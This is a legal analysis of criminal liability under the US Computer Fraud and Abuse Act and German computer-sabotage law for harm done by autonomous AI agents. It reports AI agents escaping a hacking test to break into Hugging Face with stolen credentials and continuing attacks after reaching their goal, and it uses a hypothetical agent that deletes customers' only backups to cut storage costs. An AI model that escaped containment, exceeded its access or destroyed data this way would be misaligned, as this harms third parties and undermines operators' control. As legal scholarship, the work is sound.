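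If the agents had been employees, their intent would have counted as OpenAI's under *respondeat superior*, even though its managers wanted no break-in. Since agents are not employees, a prosecutor has to find a human employee who committed the offence, including its mental element, before the doctrine can make the company guilty.

German criminal law does not convict companies at all. They can receive regulatory fines under section 30 of the *Act on Regulatory Offences*, but this again presupposes that a person in a leading position committed an offence. (Failing to supervise a business is a separate regulatory offence, for which negligence is enough.)

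Courts disagree about whether they may add up what several employees know when no single employee knows enough to be guilty. The leading case for doing so is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and a customer repeatedly took out more than that in one visit, using several cheques that were each below the limit. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. The appeals court approved, partly because a company could otherwise escape liability by dividing its knowledge among departments. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil fraud case, another appeals court rejected a similar instruction because jurors could find a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by people who had never been in contact.

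This dispute directly affects OpenAI. One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident say they did not know about the board. If a court combines what the team and the leaders knew, then OpenAI as a company restarted a hacking test knowing that agents had already got out, which would come close to recklessness. If the court does not combine them, the prosecution needs one person who knew both that agents had got out and that the test was being restarted.

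Adding up what employees knew proves less here than it did for the bank. The bank's employees together knew every fact that made the withdrawals reportable. No OpenAI employee is known to have held any part of a plan to enter Hugging Face, so adding up their knowledge can show that the company was aware of a danger, but not that it intended to break in. In the backup example it can't show even awareness, because the fact that the archives were the only copies was known to the customers, whose knowledge doesn't count as the company's.

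The agent may have had that information too, if the file names revealed it. It is harder to say whether a company knows what its software has read. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites earlier work on the difficulty of attributing an agent's knowledge to its user once the agent has gone beyond its instructions.

### Taking the machine's aims seriously

All these routes treat the agent's own aims as legally irrelevant. Some scholars think that this throws away useful information.

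Kingston describes two models besides the innocent-agent model. Under one of them, the natural-probable-consequence model, programmers or users are liable for an offence they did not plan if they knew it was a natural and probable consequence of their program. Lawyers developed this rule for accomplices who already knew of a criminal scheme, so it fits someone who helps a hacker better than it fits a hosting company. Kingston doubts that the rule can support an offence requiring knowledge when the program was built for a lawful purpose.

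Under the direct-liability model, the AI system itself is the offender. Attributing an act to it is fairly easy, and strict-liability offences such as speeding require nothing more, so a self-driving car might be guilty in its own right. For more serious offences, a court would also have to find a mental element in the system. Hallevy suggests that a malfunctioning program might have a defence similar to insanity, and that one infected with a virus might have a defence similar to coercion.

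Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, take seriously the possibility that an AI system causes a harm we would call criminal if a human had caused it, although no human is at fault. Convicting the system could express condemnation and give developers a reason to prevent similar harms. However, they conclude that more modest changes to civil and criminal law would bring similar benefits with fewer drawbacks.

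One can also describe a machine's aims without proposing to punish it. Ashton (2022), in *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms*, points out that some conduct is criminal only because of the purpose behind it. Forbidding a program to act with such a purpose, or checking afterwards whether it did, requires a definition of purpose that applies to programs. He draws on the common law to define several kinds of intent, including intent towards a means and oblique intent, which concerns side effects the actor foresees as practically certain.

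Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a definition precise enough to calculate with. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it would have been content to do something else had that result been guaranteed anyway. Let *π* be the plan the agent chose, *π′* an alternative, *X* a result of *π*, and *U* the agent's expected score. The agent intends *X* if

*U(π) ≤ U(π′, with X guaranteed)*.

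*X* must also be minimal, containing only what the comparison needs. Otherwise one could add any side effect to a real aim and call the combination intended.

In the backup example, suppose the agent's score is the monthly storage bill, and lower is better. Deleting the archives gives a bill of €6,000. The alternative plan *π′*, which leaves the archives alone and compresses other files, gives a bill of €9,000.

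| Result guaranteed in advance | Bill if the agent then leaves the archives alone | Is the result intended? |
|---|---|---|
| The bill is €6,000 | €6,000 | Yes, as the goal |
| The archives are gone from storage | €6,000 | Yes, as a means |
| The customers can no longer recover their data | €9,000 | No, it is a side effect |

For the last row, suppose a fault had already scrambled the archives beyond recovery, but they still took up the same space. The customers would already have lost everything, and the agent would still delete the files, because it gains only from the space. So the agent intended the deletion as a means, but did not intend the loss of the customers' last copies at all.

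This result helps the defence less than it seems to. Computer-damage offences typically prohibit deletion itself, and a human clerk who cleared the archives to save money would have intended to delete them. The clerk's guilt would depend mainly on what he knew about his right to do so. If the archives had names like "only_copy_do_not_delete", Ashton's oblique intent might also cover the loss, since the agent had information that made the loss practically certain.

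The calculation assumes a known score, but nobody can simply look up the score of an agent on the market. Investigators can, however, rerun the software under changed conditions and see whether it still deletes, which they can't do with a defendant. The Hugging Face break-in included a rough version of this experiment. Most of the agents kept attacking after they had the right flag, so getting the flag cannot have been their only goal.

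Mukherjee and Chang propose "operational agency" as a way to put evidence of this kind before courts without making the machine a defendant. A court would treat the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for care. The court would then use a graph of causes to trace these features to the developers, operators and users whose choices shaped them. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. None of the agents can be sued, and the user's request was too general to show intent to copy.

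The argument about safety design is convincing, since people decide whether an agent needs confirmation before it deletes something. The proxy for intent is more doubtful in a criminal trial. A conviction for an intentional offence needs evidence that someone at OpenAI pursued entry to Hugging Face, and strong evidence that the agent did is not evidence that any person did. The paper's five case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional and antitrust law.

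### Objections to a guilty machine

Most criminal lawyers deny that a machine can be blamed just because it can be described as having aims. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, give the usual reasons, which are also prominent in the German debate. To punish an offender is to tell him that he has done wrong and could have done otherwise. A robot cannot see itself as morally responsible or understand punishment as a response to guilt. Gless, Silverman and Weigend would look instead to the humans behind the robot, and would hold operators liable for negligence only if the operators failed to take reasonable measures to control the risk.

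German scholars discuss the alternative under the name "e-person". The idea gained prominence in 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for making good the damage they cause. That proposal concerned compensation, and extending it to criminal guilt would be a particularly large step in Germany, which does not convict even companies. The benefit is unclear even for compensation, because if an electronic person with no money or insurance replaced the hosting company as defendant, the company's customers would be worse off.

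Teichmann adds that treating software as a quasi-person becomes less helpful as the software grows more adaptive, because doing so obscures the deciding questions of what risk a human created and what that human intended.

Supporters of machine guilt can reply that American courts regularly convict companies, which have no feelings or conscience either. But a company consists of people who can read the judgment, pay the fine and change how they work. Krook finds holding agents themselves responsible unsatisfying on practical grounds, and the Hugging Face case supports him. The agents that joined that attack ran on at least two models, and a few other agents refused. Deleting a model would remove every copy of it, including any that had refused.

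## Can the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act reach damage nobody wanted?

An AI agent cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor using the CFAA needs a person or company with the state of mind the statute requires. One of its offences requires only recklessness about the damage, and another requires no fault about it at all, but both apply only to someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. When an agent breaks in without orders, there may be no such person.

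### Four offences and their mental states

Section 1030 also covers espionage, fraud and extortion by computer, but only four of its offences could plausibly apply to damage nobody wanted. The table follows the wording in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The prison terms are the usual maximums for a first offence.

| Offence | Act | Mental state for the access | Mental state for the damage | Maximum prison term |
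|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Entering a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and so obtaining information | Intentional | No damage needed | 1 year; 5 years if the offender sought commercial or financial gain, was furthering another crime or a tort, or obtained information worth over $5,000 |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, information, code or command and so damaging a protected computer without authorisation | No access needed, but the sending must be knowing | Intentional | 10 years if a listed serious harm follows; otherwise 1 year |
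| (a)(5)(B) | Entering a protected computer without authorisation and so causing damage | **Intentional** | **Reckless** | 5 years if a listed serious harm follows; otherwise 1 year |
| (a)(5)(C) | Entering a protected computer without authorisation and so causing damage and loss | **Intentional** | **None stated** | 1 year |

A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice covers nearly everything connected to the internet. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, so deleting a file is damage but copying it probably isn't. Loss means the victim's reasonable costs, such as investigating an intrusion and restoring what it changed. The serious harms that raise the penalty for (A) and (B) include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, damage to ten or more protected computers within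 a year, and physical injury.

Suppose an intruder guesses a password to look around a hospital's server and accidentally disables the appointments database. He didn't intend the damage, but (C) covers him because he meant to get in, and (B) covers him if he saw the risk and went ahead. A hospital technician who carelessly disables the same database while logged in to her own account commits neither offence, because her access was authorised and the statute covers careless damage only when it results from unauthorised access.

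### The Morris worm

The rule that an intruder is liable for damage he did not want predates the Act's current wording. It goes back to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a program that crashed computers across the early internet.

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell in the autumn of 1988. To show how weak network security was, he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It got in by exploiting errors in two common programs, one for sending mail and one for looking up users, by using a feature that let some users move between computers without a password, and by guessing passwords.

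Morris did not want to crash anything. A worm that slowed computers down would attract attention, so he kept it small and designed it to skip any computer that reported already having a copy. An administrator could have kept the worm out by making a computer falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it got that report. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer, and one that reported a copy 70 times would end up with ten extra copies.

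Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT, to hide its origin. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message got through too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the trial court gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

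The 1986 version of the statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information or prevents its authorised use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. In his appeal, Morris mainly argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. The legislative history gave him some support, since a House committee had described the offence as "malicious damage".

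The court disagreed, chiefly because Congress had removed the word "knowingly" from the part of the law about damage. The 1984 version had used the word twice, once before the access and once before the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally", which it put only before the access. A Senate report explained that Congress wanted to spare people whose entry was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless", such as someone who stumbles into another person's files. That concern was about access, and there was less reason to protect someone who had broken in on purpose from the consequences.

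Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could lawfully send mail to other computers on the network. The court answered that he had used a hole in the mail program to get into computers where he had no account, rather than using the program to send mail.

Congress rewrote the provision in 1994 and again in 1996, when it created separate offences for different levels of fault. Amendments in 2001 and 2008 changed the harm thresholds and gave the offences their present form. The rewritten provision keeps the result in *Morris* but ties punishment more closely to fault. Today Morris would probably be charged under (B), because he knew that multiple copies could crash a computer and deliberately weakened the check that prevented them. If a jury thought he had honestly misjudged the risk, (C) would still cover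 him, with a maximum sentence of one year in prison for a first offence.

### Where the comparison with an escaped agent fails

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, cites *Morris* to argue that the CFAA could apply to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. It points out that the worm in that case spread and did damage without further direction from its creator.

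The comparison is good but limited. Morris could not steer the worm after he released it, but that did not excuse him, and neither did his built-in precautions, because they failed. A company is in the same position if it orders its agent to enter somebody else's computer and the agent does so deliberately, then breaks something by accident. The company can't escape liability under (B) or (C) by pointing out that the agent chose its own steps.

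But Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines. He wrote the four methods it used to get in, and only the number of copies it made surprised him. OpenAI had built an enclosure to keep its agents out of other people's machines and did not expect them to get into any.

A closer comparison would be a hypothetical Morris who tests his worm on a closed laboratory network and sees it escape through a flaw nobody knew about. He intended it to attack only his own machines, which he was free to do. On the Second Circuit's reading of the Senate report, the worm's entry into other people's computers would be inadvertent or careless, and his conviction would be hard to uphold. *Morris* settles that a defendant need not have wanted the damage, but it is of little use to a prosecutor when the defendant did not intend the access either.

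The other case that Cohen and colleagues cite is *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a carmaker remotely sent a software update to a customer's vehicle and the update did damage that nobody had intended. A federal court in Georgia held that the customer had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires. This was a civil case at an early stage, when a judge asks only whether the alleged facts would be enough if true. The case also has the same limit as Morris's, because the company meant to reach the car, just as Morris meant to reach the computers.

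*Bowen* could still matter to AI developers. If the developer in the backup example pushed a new version of its agent onto the hosting company's servers without permission, and that version began deleting files, the developer would have intended the access. The dispute would then be about whether the developer had authorisation and about the damage, where the statute is much stricter.

### The backup example: careless damage by an insider

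The hosting company was authorized to access its own storage system, and it gave the agent that access. This rules out (B) and (C), which require access without authorization, regardless of the lost archives.

Offence (a)(2) also covers exceeding authorised access, but it probably does not reach the agent's deletion of the archives. The statute defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that one is not entitled to obtain or alter. Deleting someone's archive might count as altering it. However, the Supreme Court narrowed the definition in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who sold information from a database he was allowed to use. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) summarises the test as whether a technological gate keeps the person out of that part of the system. No gate kept the agent away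 from the archives. Offence (a)(2) also requires the person to obtain information, and the agent deleted it instead.

That leaves (A), which requires no unauthorised access. Deletion is damage, and an agent's instructions to a storage system are commands in the ordinary sense. But (A) requires that the defendant intended the damage, and the staff neither wanted nor expected any deletions.

In the variant, a trial run had already deleted live files, and the manager who ordered the full run may have read the report about it. The case for recklessness there was serious, but the manager would still not be convicted under the CFAA, because only (B) covers reckless damage and it requires unauthorised access. (C) also requires unauthorised access, so it doesn't reach a manager who knowingly risks thousands of customers' files. It doesn't require recklessness, however, so a teenager who breaks into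 the same system and deletes one file by mistake can be guilty under it.

The Senate report says the 1986 damage offence was aimed at "outsiders". If reckless damage by insiders were also a federal crime, many system administrators could face prosecution for mistakes at work. Congress's reason for sparing insiders seems weaker for a company that gives an agent access to thousands of customers' data, because the agent can do far more harm than one administrator usually could.

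The outcome would reverse if the company knew it lacked permission to enter the computer. Suppose the agent had the same goal but managed storage on the customers' own servers, and one customer wrote to withdraw its permission. The manager read the letter and sent the agent in anyway, and the agent deleted the backups, causing the same loss. The company would then have intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, using the agent as its tool, and (C) would cover the loss even if nobody could have foreseen it.

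### The Hugging Face intrusion: access nobody ordered

Most of the elements missing from the backup example are present in this case. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* went through them soon after OpenAI identified itself. Hugging Face's servers are protected computers, and an intruder who uses stolen credentials plainly has no authorisation. The agents also obtained information, although the only customer content they accessed, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. If a human had done this on purpose, (a)(2) would easily apply.

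Damage is less certain, because the agents destroyed little. A prosecutor would argue that running foreign code on a server impairs the system's integrity. The defence could answer that Hugging Face rebuilt its machines as a precaution, so the cost counts as a loss but does not prove damage. The work of outside forensic specialists probably pushed the loss past $5,000 quickly, but (B) and (C) also require damage.

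The main obstacle is the word "intentionally" in the Act. Above the Law's article first discusses the intent of the models, which were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face, and then considers who legally had that intent. If a court treats an AI system as a tool, as Judge Smith did in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the intent must belong to a person, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents inside Hugging Face.

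Cohen and colleagues think (B) offers a way to avoid this problem. OpenAI took a very capable model, told it to exploit software flaws, deliberately switched off safeguards and left it with a restricted connection to the outside world. A prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk.

Under (B), a defendant must intentionally enter without authorisation and then recklessly cause damage. Running a dangerous test may well have been reckless, and it might make someone reckless about the entry, but the statute has no offence of reckless entry. Congress plainly could have applied "recklessly" to the entry, because it did so for the damage. The judges who ruled against Morris reasoned in the same way, drawing conclusions from where Congress had put its adverb.

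A prosecutor could try to fix the theory by arguing that anyone who releases a hacking agent with a route to the internet intends it to enter whatever it reaches. That would fit a company that did not care where its agent went, but not one that tried, however badly, to contain it. The Second Circuit quoted a Senate report describing people who show "a clear intent to enter" files belonging to someone else.

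Above the Law also doubts that the test was criminally reckless. It compares the test to a crash test with the brakes removed, and says that switching off a model's guardrails is the industry's standard way to measure its hacking ability. This addresses the complaint about guardrails, but not the complaint that OpenAI didn't use its existing monitors on these tests, which it should have done even with the guardrails off.

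Cohen and colleagues sensibly advise companies to write down each decision to reduce safeguards, with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it, because the record can help against a charge of recklessness. But it can also help prosecutors, because a written assessment shows that the company saw the risk, which is usually the part of recklessness they find hardest to prove. The record protects the company only if the precautions were reasonable for the risk it described.

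A prosecutor would have an even weaker case against Anthropic, because its models got out through a faulty set-up that its staff had not noticed. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems, which is more than the ten protected computers that can raise the penalty under (B), but that penalty applies only if the entry was intentional.

### Looking away on purpose

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, American courts treat deliberate ignorance as meeting a knowledge requirement. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory by the law firm Alston & Bird on agents that break into systems by themselves, predicts that the doctrine will matter when an organisation runs very capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they get their results.

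The leading modern case on willful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent dispute. A manufacturer copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court chose these conditions to keep the doctrine narrower than recklessness, so being aware of a serious risk and failing to investigate is not enough.

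The closest OpenAI comes to willful blindness is its admission that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. It would be willful blindness if, for example, an email showed that a manager kept the monitors off because he strongly suspected the agents were attacking outside companies and did not want a record of it. The admission alone falls some way short of that, because companies leave out useful precautions for many ordinary reasons, including haste and cost.

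The doctrine is also limited because it establishes knowledge, whereas the CFAA requires intentional access. It would work better against a company that deliberately sends an agent into a customer's system but refuses to open the customer's letters because it suspects they withdraw permission. That company intends the access and has avoided learning only that it is unauthorised.

### Do repeated incidents turn ignorance into knowledge?

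Elimu Kajunju's argument that only the first company could plead ignorance would make such an email unnecessary. Alston & Bird think criminal intent would be hard to prove if an agent authorised to look for weaknesses in a defined environment broke out into someone else's systems. But they assume that there were no similar incidents before. Ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or a failure to respond to repeated signs of trouble could change their answer.

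Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI has said that it is investigating. The law firm also cites reports of attempted hacks of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. IBTimes UK reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the 80 or more alleged losses of control by mid-November. CBS News reports that the state also alleges the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

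These facts make it hard to deny awareness of a general risk, but they are much less useful under the CFAA. A laboratory that knows its agents sometimes break out does not yet know that today's agent will enter a particular company's servers. Even that knowledge might not be enough, because in 1986 Congress deliberately changed the mental state required for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally". Kajunju told Johnson that a further break-in would be "at a minimum knowing", which would have satisfied the 1984 wording, but the statute now requires intent.

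A prosecutor could reasonably reply that courts have traditionally treated a result as intended if the defendant was practically certain it would follow, whether or not he wanted it. If a laboratory reran the same test with the same flawed containment after a dozen break-ins, a jury might find that it knew another was practically certain and went ahead anyway. This is probably the strongest criminal case possible under the present wording. But it requires a laboratory that changed almost nothing between runs, because any repair, even an inadequate one, is evidence that the laboratory expected the next run to be different.

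The case is much easier to make if someone learns of a break-in while it is happening and lets it continue. California's complaint describes an episode on 20 September that comes close to this. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that an agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot, that OpenAI detected this within minutes, and that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Even if this is accurate, it may not show that any person knew during those two hours, and querying an outside chatbot is not obviously a break-in. If an agent clearly broke into a system while a reviewer watched and did nothing, it would be difficult to call the continued access unintentional.

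### What federal prosecutors say they will charge

The Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, the chapter of its manual that tells federal prosecutors when to bring such cases, makes a charge even less likely. The Department last updated it in May 2022, well before these incidents. For offences based on access without authorisation, including (B) and (C), prosecutors may bring charges only if nobody entitled to give the defendant permission had given it, the defendant knew at the time of the conduct the facts that made the access unauthorised, and a prosecution would serve the Department's goals.

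In the Hugging Face case, the second condition is the hard one to meet. OpenAI's staff started the test in July without knowing that an agent would enter Hugging Face, and they found out only after the break-in. The manual says prosecutors can prove awareness through security technology the defendant encountered, warnings sent to the defendant, or the defendant's own statements. The agents encountered such technology, and one of them wrote that its attack was "arguably unauthorized". But the defendant would be OpenAI or one of its employees, and the manual does not say that a company knows what its software has written.

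Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who would not look to a CFAA charge for these incidents, reads the law similarly. He also told Johnson that an amendment might not help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. His objection has some merit, because a statute written around the AI agents of 2026 could become outdated. But Congress could keep the law neutral by lowering the mental state required for access, whatever tool the defendant used. That change would also criminalize careless people using ordinary software.

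Under the manual, prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI was studying security in good faith, but the exception may not cover it. By definition, the researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. OpenAI was measuring its own models, and nobody was trying to make Hugging Face safer. The enclosure is evidence that OpenAI designed the test to avoid harm, but the missing monitors count against that.

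One factor in the manual, the need for deterrence, favours prosecution. That need may be greater when the activity is part of a new or expanding area of crime or uses a novel technique. This affects whether a case is worth bringing, but prosecutors must still prove every element of the offence. The policy is internal guidance that defendants cannot enforce in court. The Department could change it, but the statute would still contain the word "intentionally".

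### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the CFAA and other criminal statutes against anyone who "utilizes AI" to illegally break into or damage a computer. One example it gives is using AI agents to take data for a later unlawful purpose.

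An executive order cannot create a federal crime or change the elements of an existing one, and Alston & Bird note that this order does not widen the CFAA. Cohen and colleagues write that because of the order, companies may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago", but this is true only of the chance of being investigated. The order also refers to access that is already illegal, so it assumes the point in dispute. Its section heading, "Protection Against Criminal Actors", and the verb "utilizes" suggest that its drafters had in mind a person who uses AI to break in.

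Above the Law also argues that the order may not fit the Hugging Face case because the agents did not use the stolen data for a further crime. This reading is too narrow. The order mentions later unlawful use only in its example, and its main instruction covers illegal access by itself. The order would apply if a prosecutor could prove intentional access.

### No criminal charge by late November 2026

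By late November 2026, no prosecutor had announced a criminal charge over any of these break-ins, and no one had publicly confirmed a federal criminal investigation. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reports that some legal experts think a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden. They cite the autonomy of the attacks and the lack of evidence that anyone designed the models to hack into other networks.

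Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti, whom Tucker interviewed, compared a developer to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, and so is responsible. This is an argument for punishing failure to control a known danger, whereas the CFAA punishes people for breaking in. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, likewise argues that hacking law assumes a human who intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would create both criminal and civil liability.

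Official action so far has been civil. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Victims can also sue under section 1030(g) of the CFAA, but, like prosecutors, they have to show a violation of the statute.

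In Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, Attorney General Bonta refers to a formal investigation by "the Department of Justice", meaning California's justice department rather than the federal one. That investigation preceded the civil suit he filed in November. Federal investigators often keep criminal inquiries secret, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so the lack of an announcement does not rule out a criminal investigation.

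## Can the German computer sabotage offence reach such damage?

In the variant of the backup example, the manager who started the full run after a bad trial would not be liable under the CFAA, because the company had lawful access to the files. That defence would fail in Germany, where deleting someone else's data can be an offence however the person got access to it. But German prosecutors would have to prove that the manager intended the deletion, and even gross carelessness is not enough. The outcome therefore depends on the minimum that counts as intent, which German courts have defined mainly in cases about killings.

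### Sections 303a and 303b

Computer sabotage under section 303b builds on a simpler offence in section 303a of the *Criminal Code*. Under section 303a, anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses, renders unusable or alters data faces up to two years in prison or a fine. As the Council of Europe summarises German law, "data" here means data stored or transmitted electronically, magnetically or in another form that people cannot perceive directly. Suppressing data means keeping it from the person entitled to it, and a temporary loss can be enough. The act is unlawful only if someone else had a right to the data, so people can normally delete their own files.

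For computer sabotage, the prosecution must also show that the data processing was of substantial importance to another person and that the offender seriously disrupted it. The official English translation has only "interferes with". The German wording, which a student handout called *§ 303b Computersabotage* reproduces, is *erheblich stört*, "seriously disrupts", and the German wording is the law. The offender must have caused the disruption in one of three ways:

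| Paragraph 1 | How the offender causes the disruption | Example | Mental element |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | Committing the offence in section 303a | Deleting a shop's order database | Intent, including conditional intent |
| No. 2 | Entering or transmitting data | Flooding a website with requests until it stops responding | Intent, plus the intention of causing someone a disadvantage |
| No. 3 | Destroying, damaging, removing or altering a computer system or data carrier, or making it unusable | Smashing a server's disks | Intent, including conditional intent |

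No. 2 dates from 2007, when a government bill adapted German law to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention and an EU decision on attacks on information systems. Everyone who uses the internet enters and transmits data, so No. 2 also requires an intention to cause a disadvantage. This separates an attacker from customers who crash a ticket shop by all arriving at once. The person must have aimed at the disadvantage or, on the usual reading, known that it was practically certain; accepting that it might happen is not enough. No. 2 is therefore almost useless against an operator who wanted no harm, which leaves No. 1 as the realistic charge.

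The maximum penalty for computer sabotage is three years in prison, or five if the data processing was of substantial importance to someone else's business or to a public authority. Especially serious cases involving such a business or authority carry six months to ten years. These are typically cases that cause major financial loss or endanger the supply of vital goods. Attempts are also punishable.

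Except in those especially serious cases, section 303c allows a prosecution only if the victim requests one or the prosecutors see a special public interest in it. Section 77b gives the victim three months to make the request, starting when they know about the act and who committed it. When an AI agent did the damage, the victim may learn who committed the act late, because tracing the agent to a company doesn't identify which person there to accuse. The hosting company's customers might also prefer compensation to a criminal trial.

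### Careless deletion is not a crime

Under section 15, a court can punish negligence only where the law expressly provides for it. Neither section 303b nor section 303a (German text in lexmea's *§ 303a StGB*) does so. Someone who carelessly wipes every computer in another person's warehouse therefore has not committed computer sabotage. The omission is almost certainly deliberate, since the same code punishes negligent arson. Carelessly burning down that warehouse carries up to five years in prison under section 306d.

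There are decent reasons to punish carelessness with fire but not careless deletion of data. Fires kill people, and a crime of careless deletion would make offenders of many ordinary office workers. The second reason is weaker when a company gives an agent the power to delete the files of thousands of customers, but a court cannot add a negligence offence that the legislature left out. Other German offences do cover negligence, and a company can be fined for poor supervision, but a careless operator still does not commit computer sabotage.

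Recent reform proposals have focused more on the risk that the law punishes too much. In a draft reform of computer crime law, the Federal Ministry of Justice (BMJ, 2024) warned that the existing offences, including sections 303a and 303b, could deter security researchers from looking for flaws in other people's systems, although society wants this research done.

### What it means to accept a result

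Section 303a requires only conditional intent, the lowest form of intent. The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest court for criminal cases, restated the test for it in *4 StR 482/19* (2020), its second ruling on the Berlin street race mentioned earlier. For a killing, the knowledge part of the test requires the offender to recognise death as a possible and not entirely remote consequence of the act. The acceptance part requires them to approve of the death or at least resign themselves to it for the sake of their goal, even if they are indifferent to it or would rather avoid it. Someone who sees the same danger but trusts seriously, and not just vaguely, that nobody will die is consciously negligent.

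In the leather-strap case of 1955 (BGHSt 7, 363), the BGH held that a person legally "approves" of an unwanted result if they accept it for the sake of a goal they cannot otherwise reach. Two men wanted to rob an acquaintance and first thought of throttling him with a leather strap until he passed out. They realised that this might kill him, so they decided to knock him out with a sandbag instead, but took the strap along. The sandbag burst without stunning him. They then used the strap, and he died. They had not wanted him dead and even tried to revive him, but the BGH still upheld the finding of intent.

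So an operator cannot escape liability just by proving that nobody wanted the damage. However, the robbers had discussed the exact danger and chosen the dangerous method anyway, and few operators will have left such clear evidence.

In the Berlin case, two men raced each other along the Kurfürstendamm shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016. One of them, H, drove through a red light at 160 to 170 km/h and hit a car that was crossing on green, killing its driver. H could not see into the side street and knew that if a car came out of it, he would notice too late to react. The trial court found that he had seen the danger to people in crossing cars and accepted it in order to win. In 2020 the BGH upheld his murder conviction. It overturned the murder conviction of the other driver, N, because the trial court had not shown that the two men had jointly decided to risk killing someone, rather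 than just to race.

Defendants rarely admit to having accepted a death, so courts infer it, largely from how dangerous the conduct was. The BGH treats danger as an essential indicator of both knowledge and acceptance, but never the only one, so a court must also consider the defendant's personality, state of mind, motives and way of acting. One can object that inferring both from the same danger makes acceptance a fiction, because the test then seems to have only one part. In *2 BvR 1404/20*, the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) found no breach of the constitution's requirement that criminal offences be clearly defined. It accepted that a court could infer both knowledge and acceptance from the particular danger of the race, provided it considered all the circumstances of the case.

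### An operator who hoped the safeguards would hold

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory's test environment and alters files on another company's server. The laboratory repairs the flaw that let the agent out and restarts the test, but a second agent escapes and does the same elsewhere. The person who ordered the restart says they trusted the repair.

This is a good defence if the trust had a factual basis. An engineer who tested the repair, limited what the agent could reach and had someone ready to stop it had reasons to expect a good outcome. H had no such reasons, since he could neither see the cross traffic nor brake in time, and could only hope that nobody was coming. A manager who restarts an agent after hearing only that "someone has looked at it" falls between these two cases. If the manager knew of easy precautions and didn't take them, that would count against the claim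 of serious trust.

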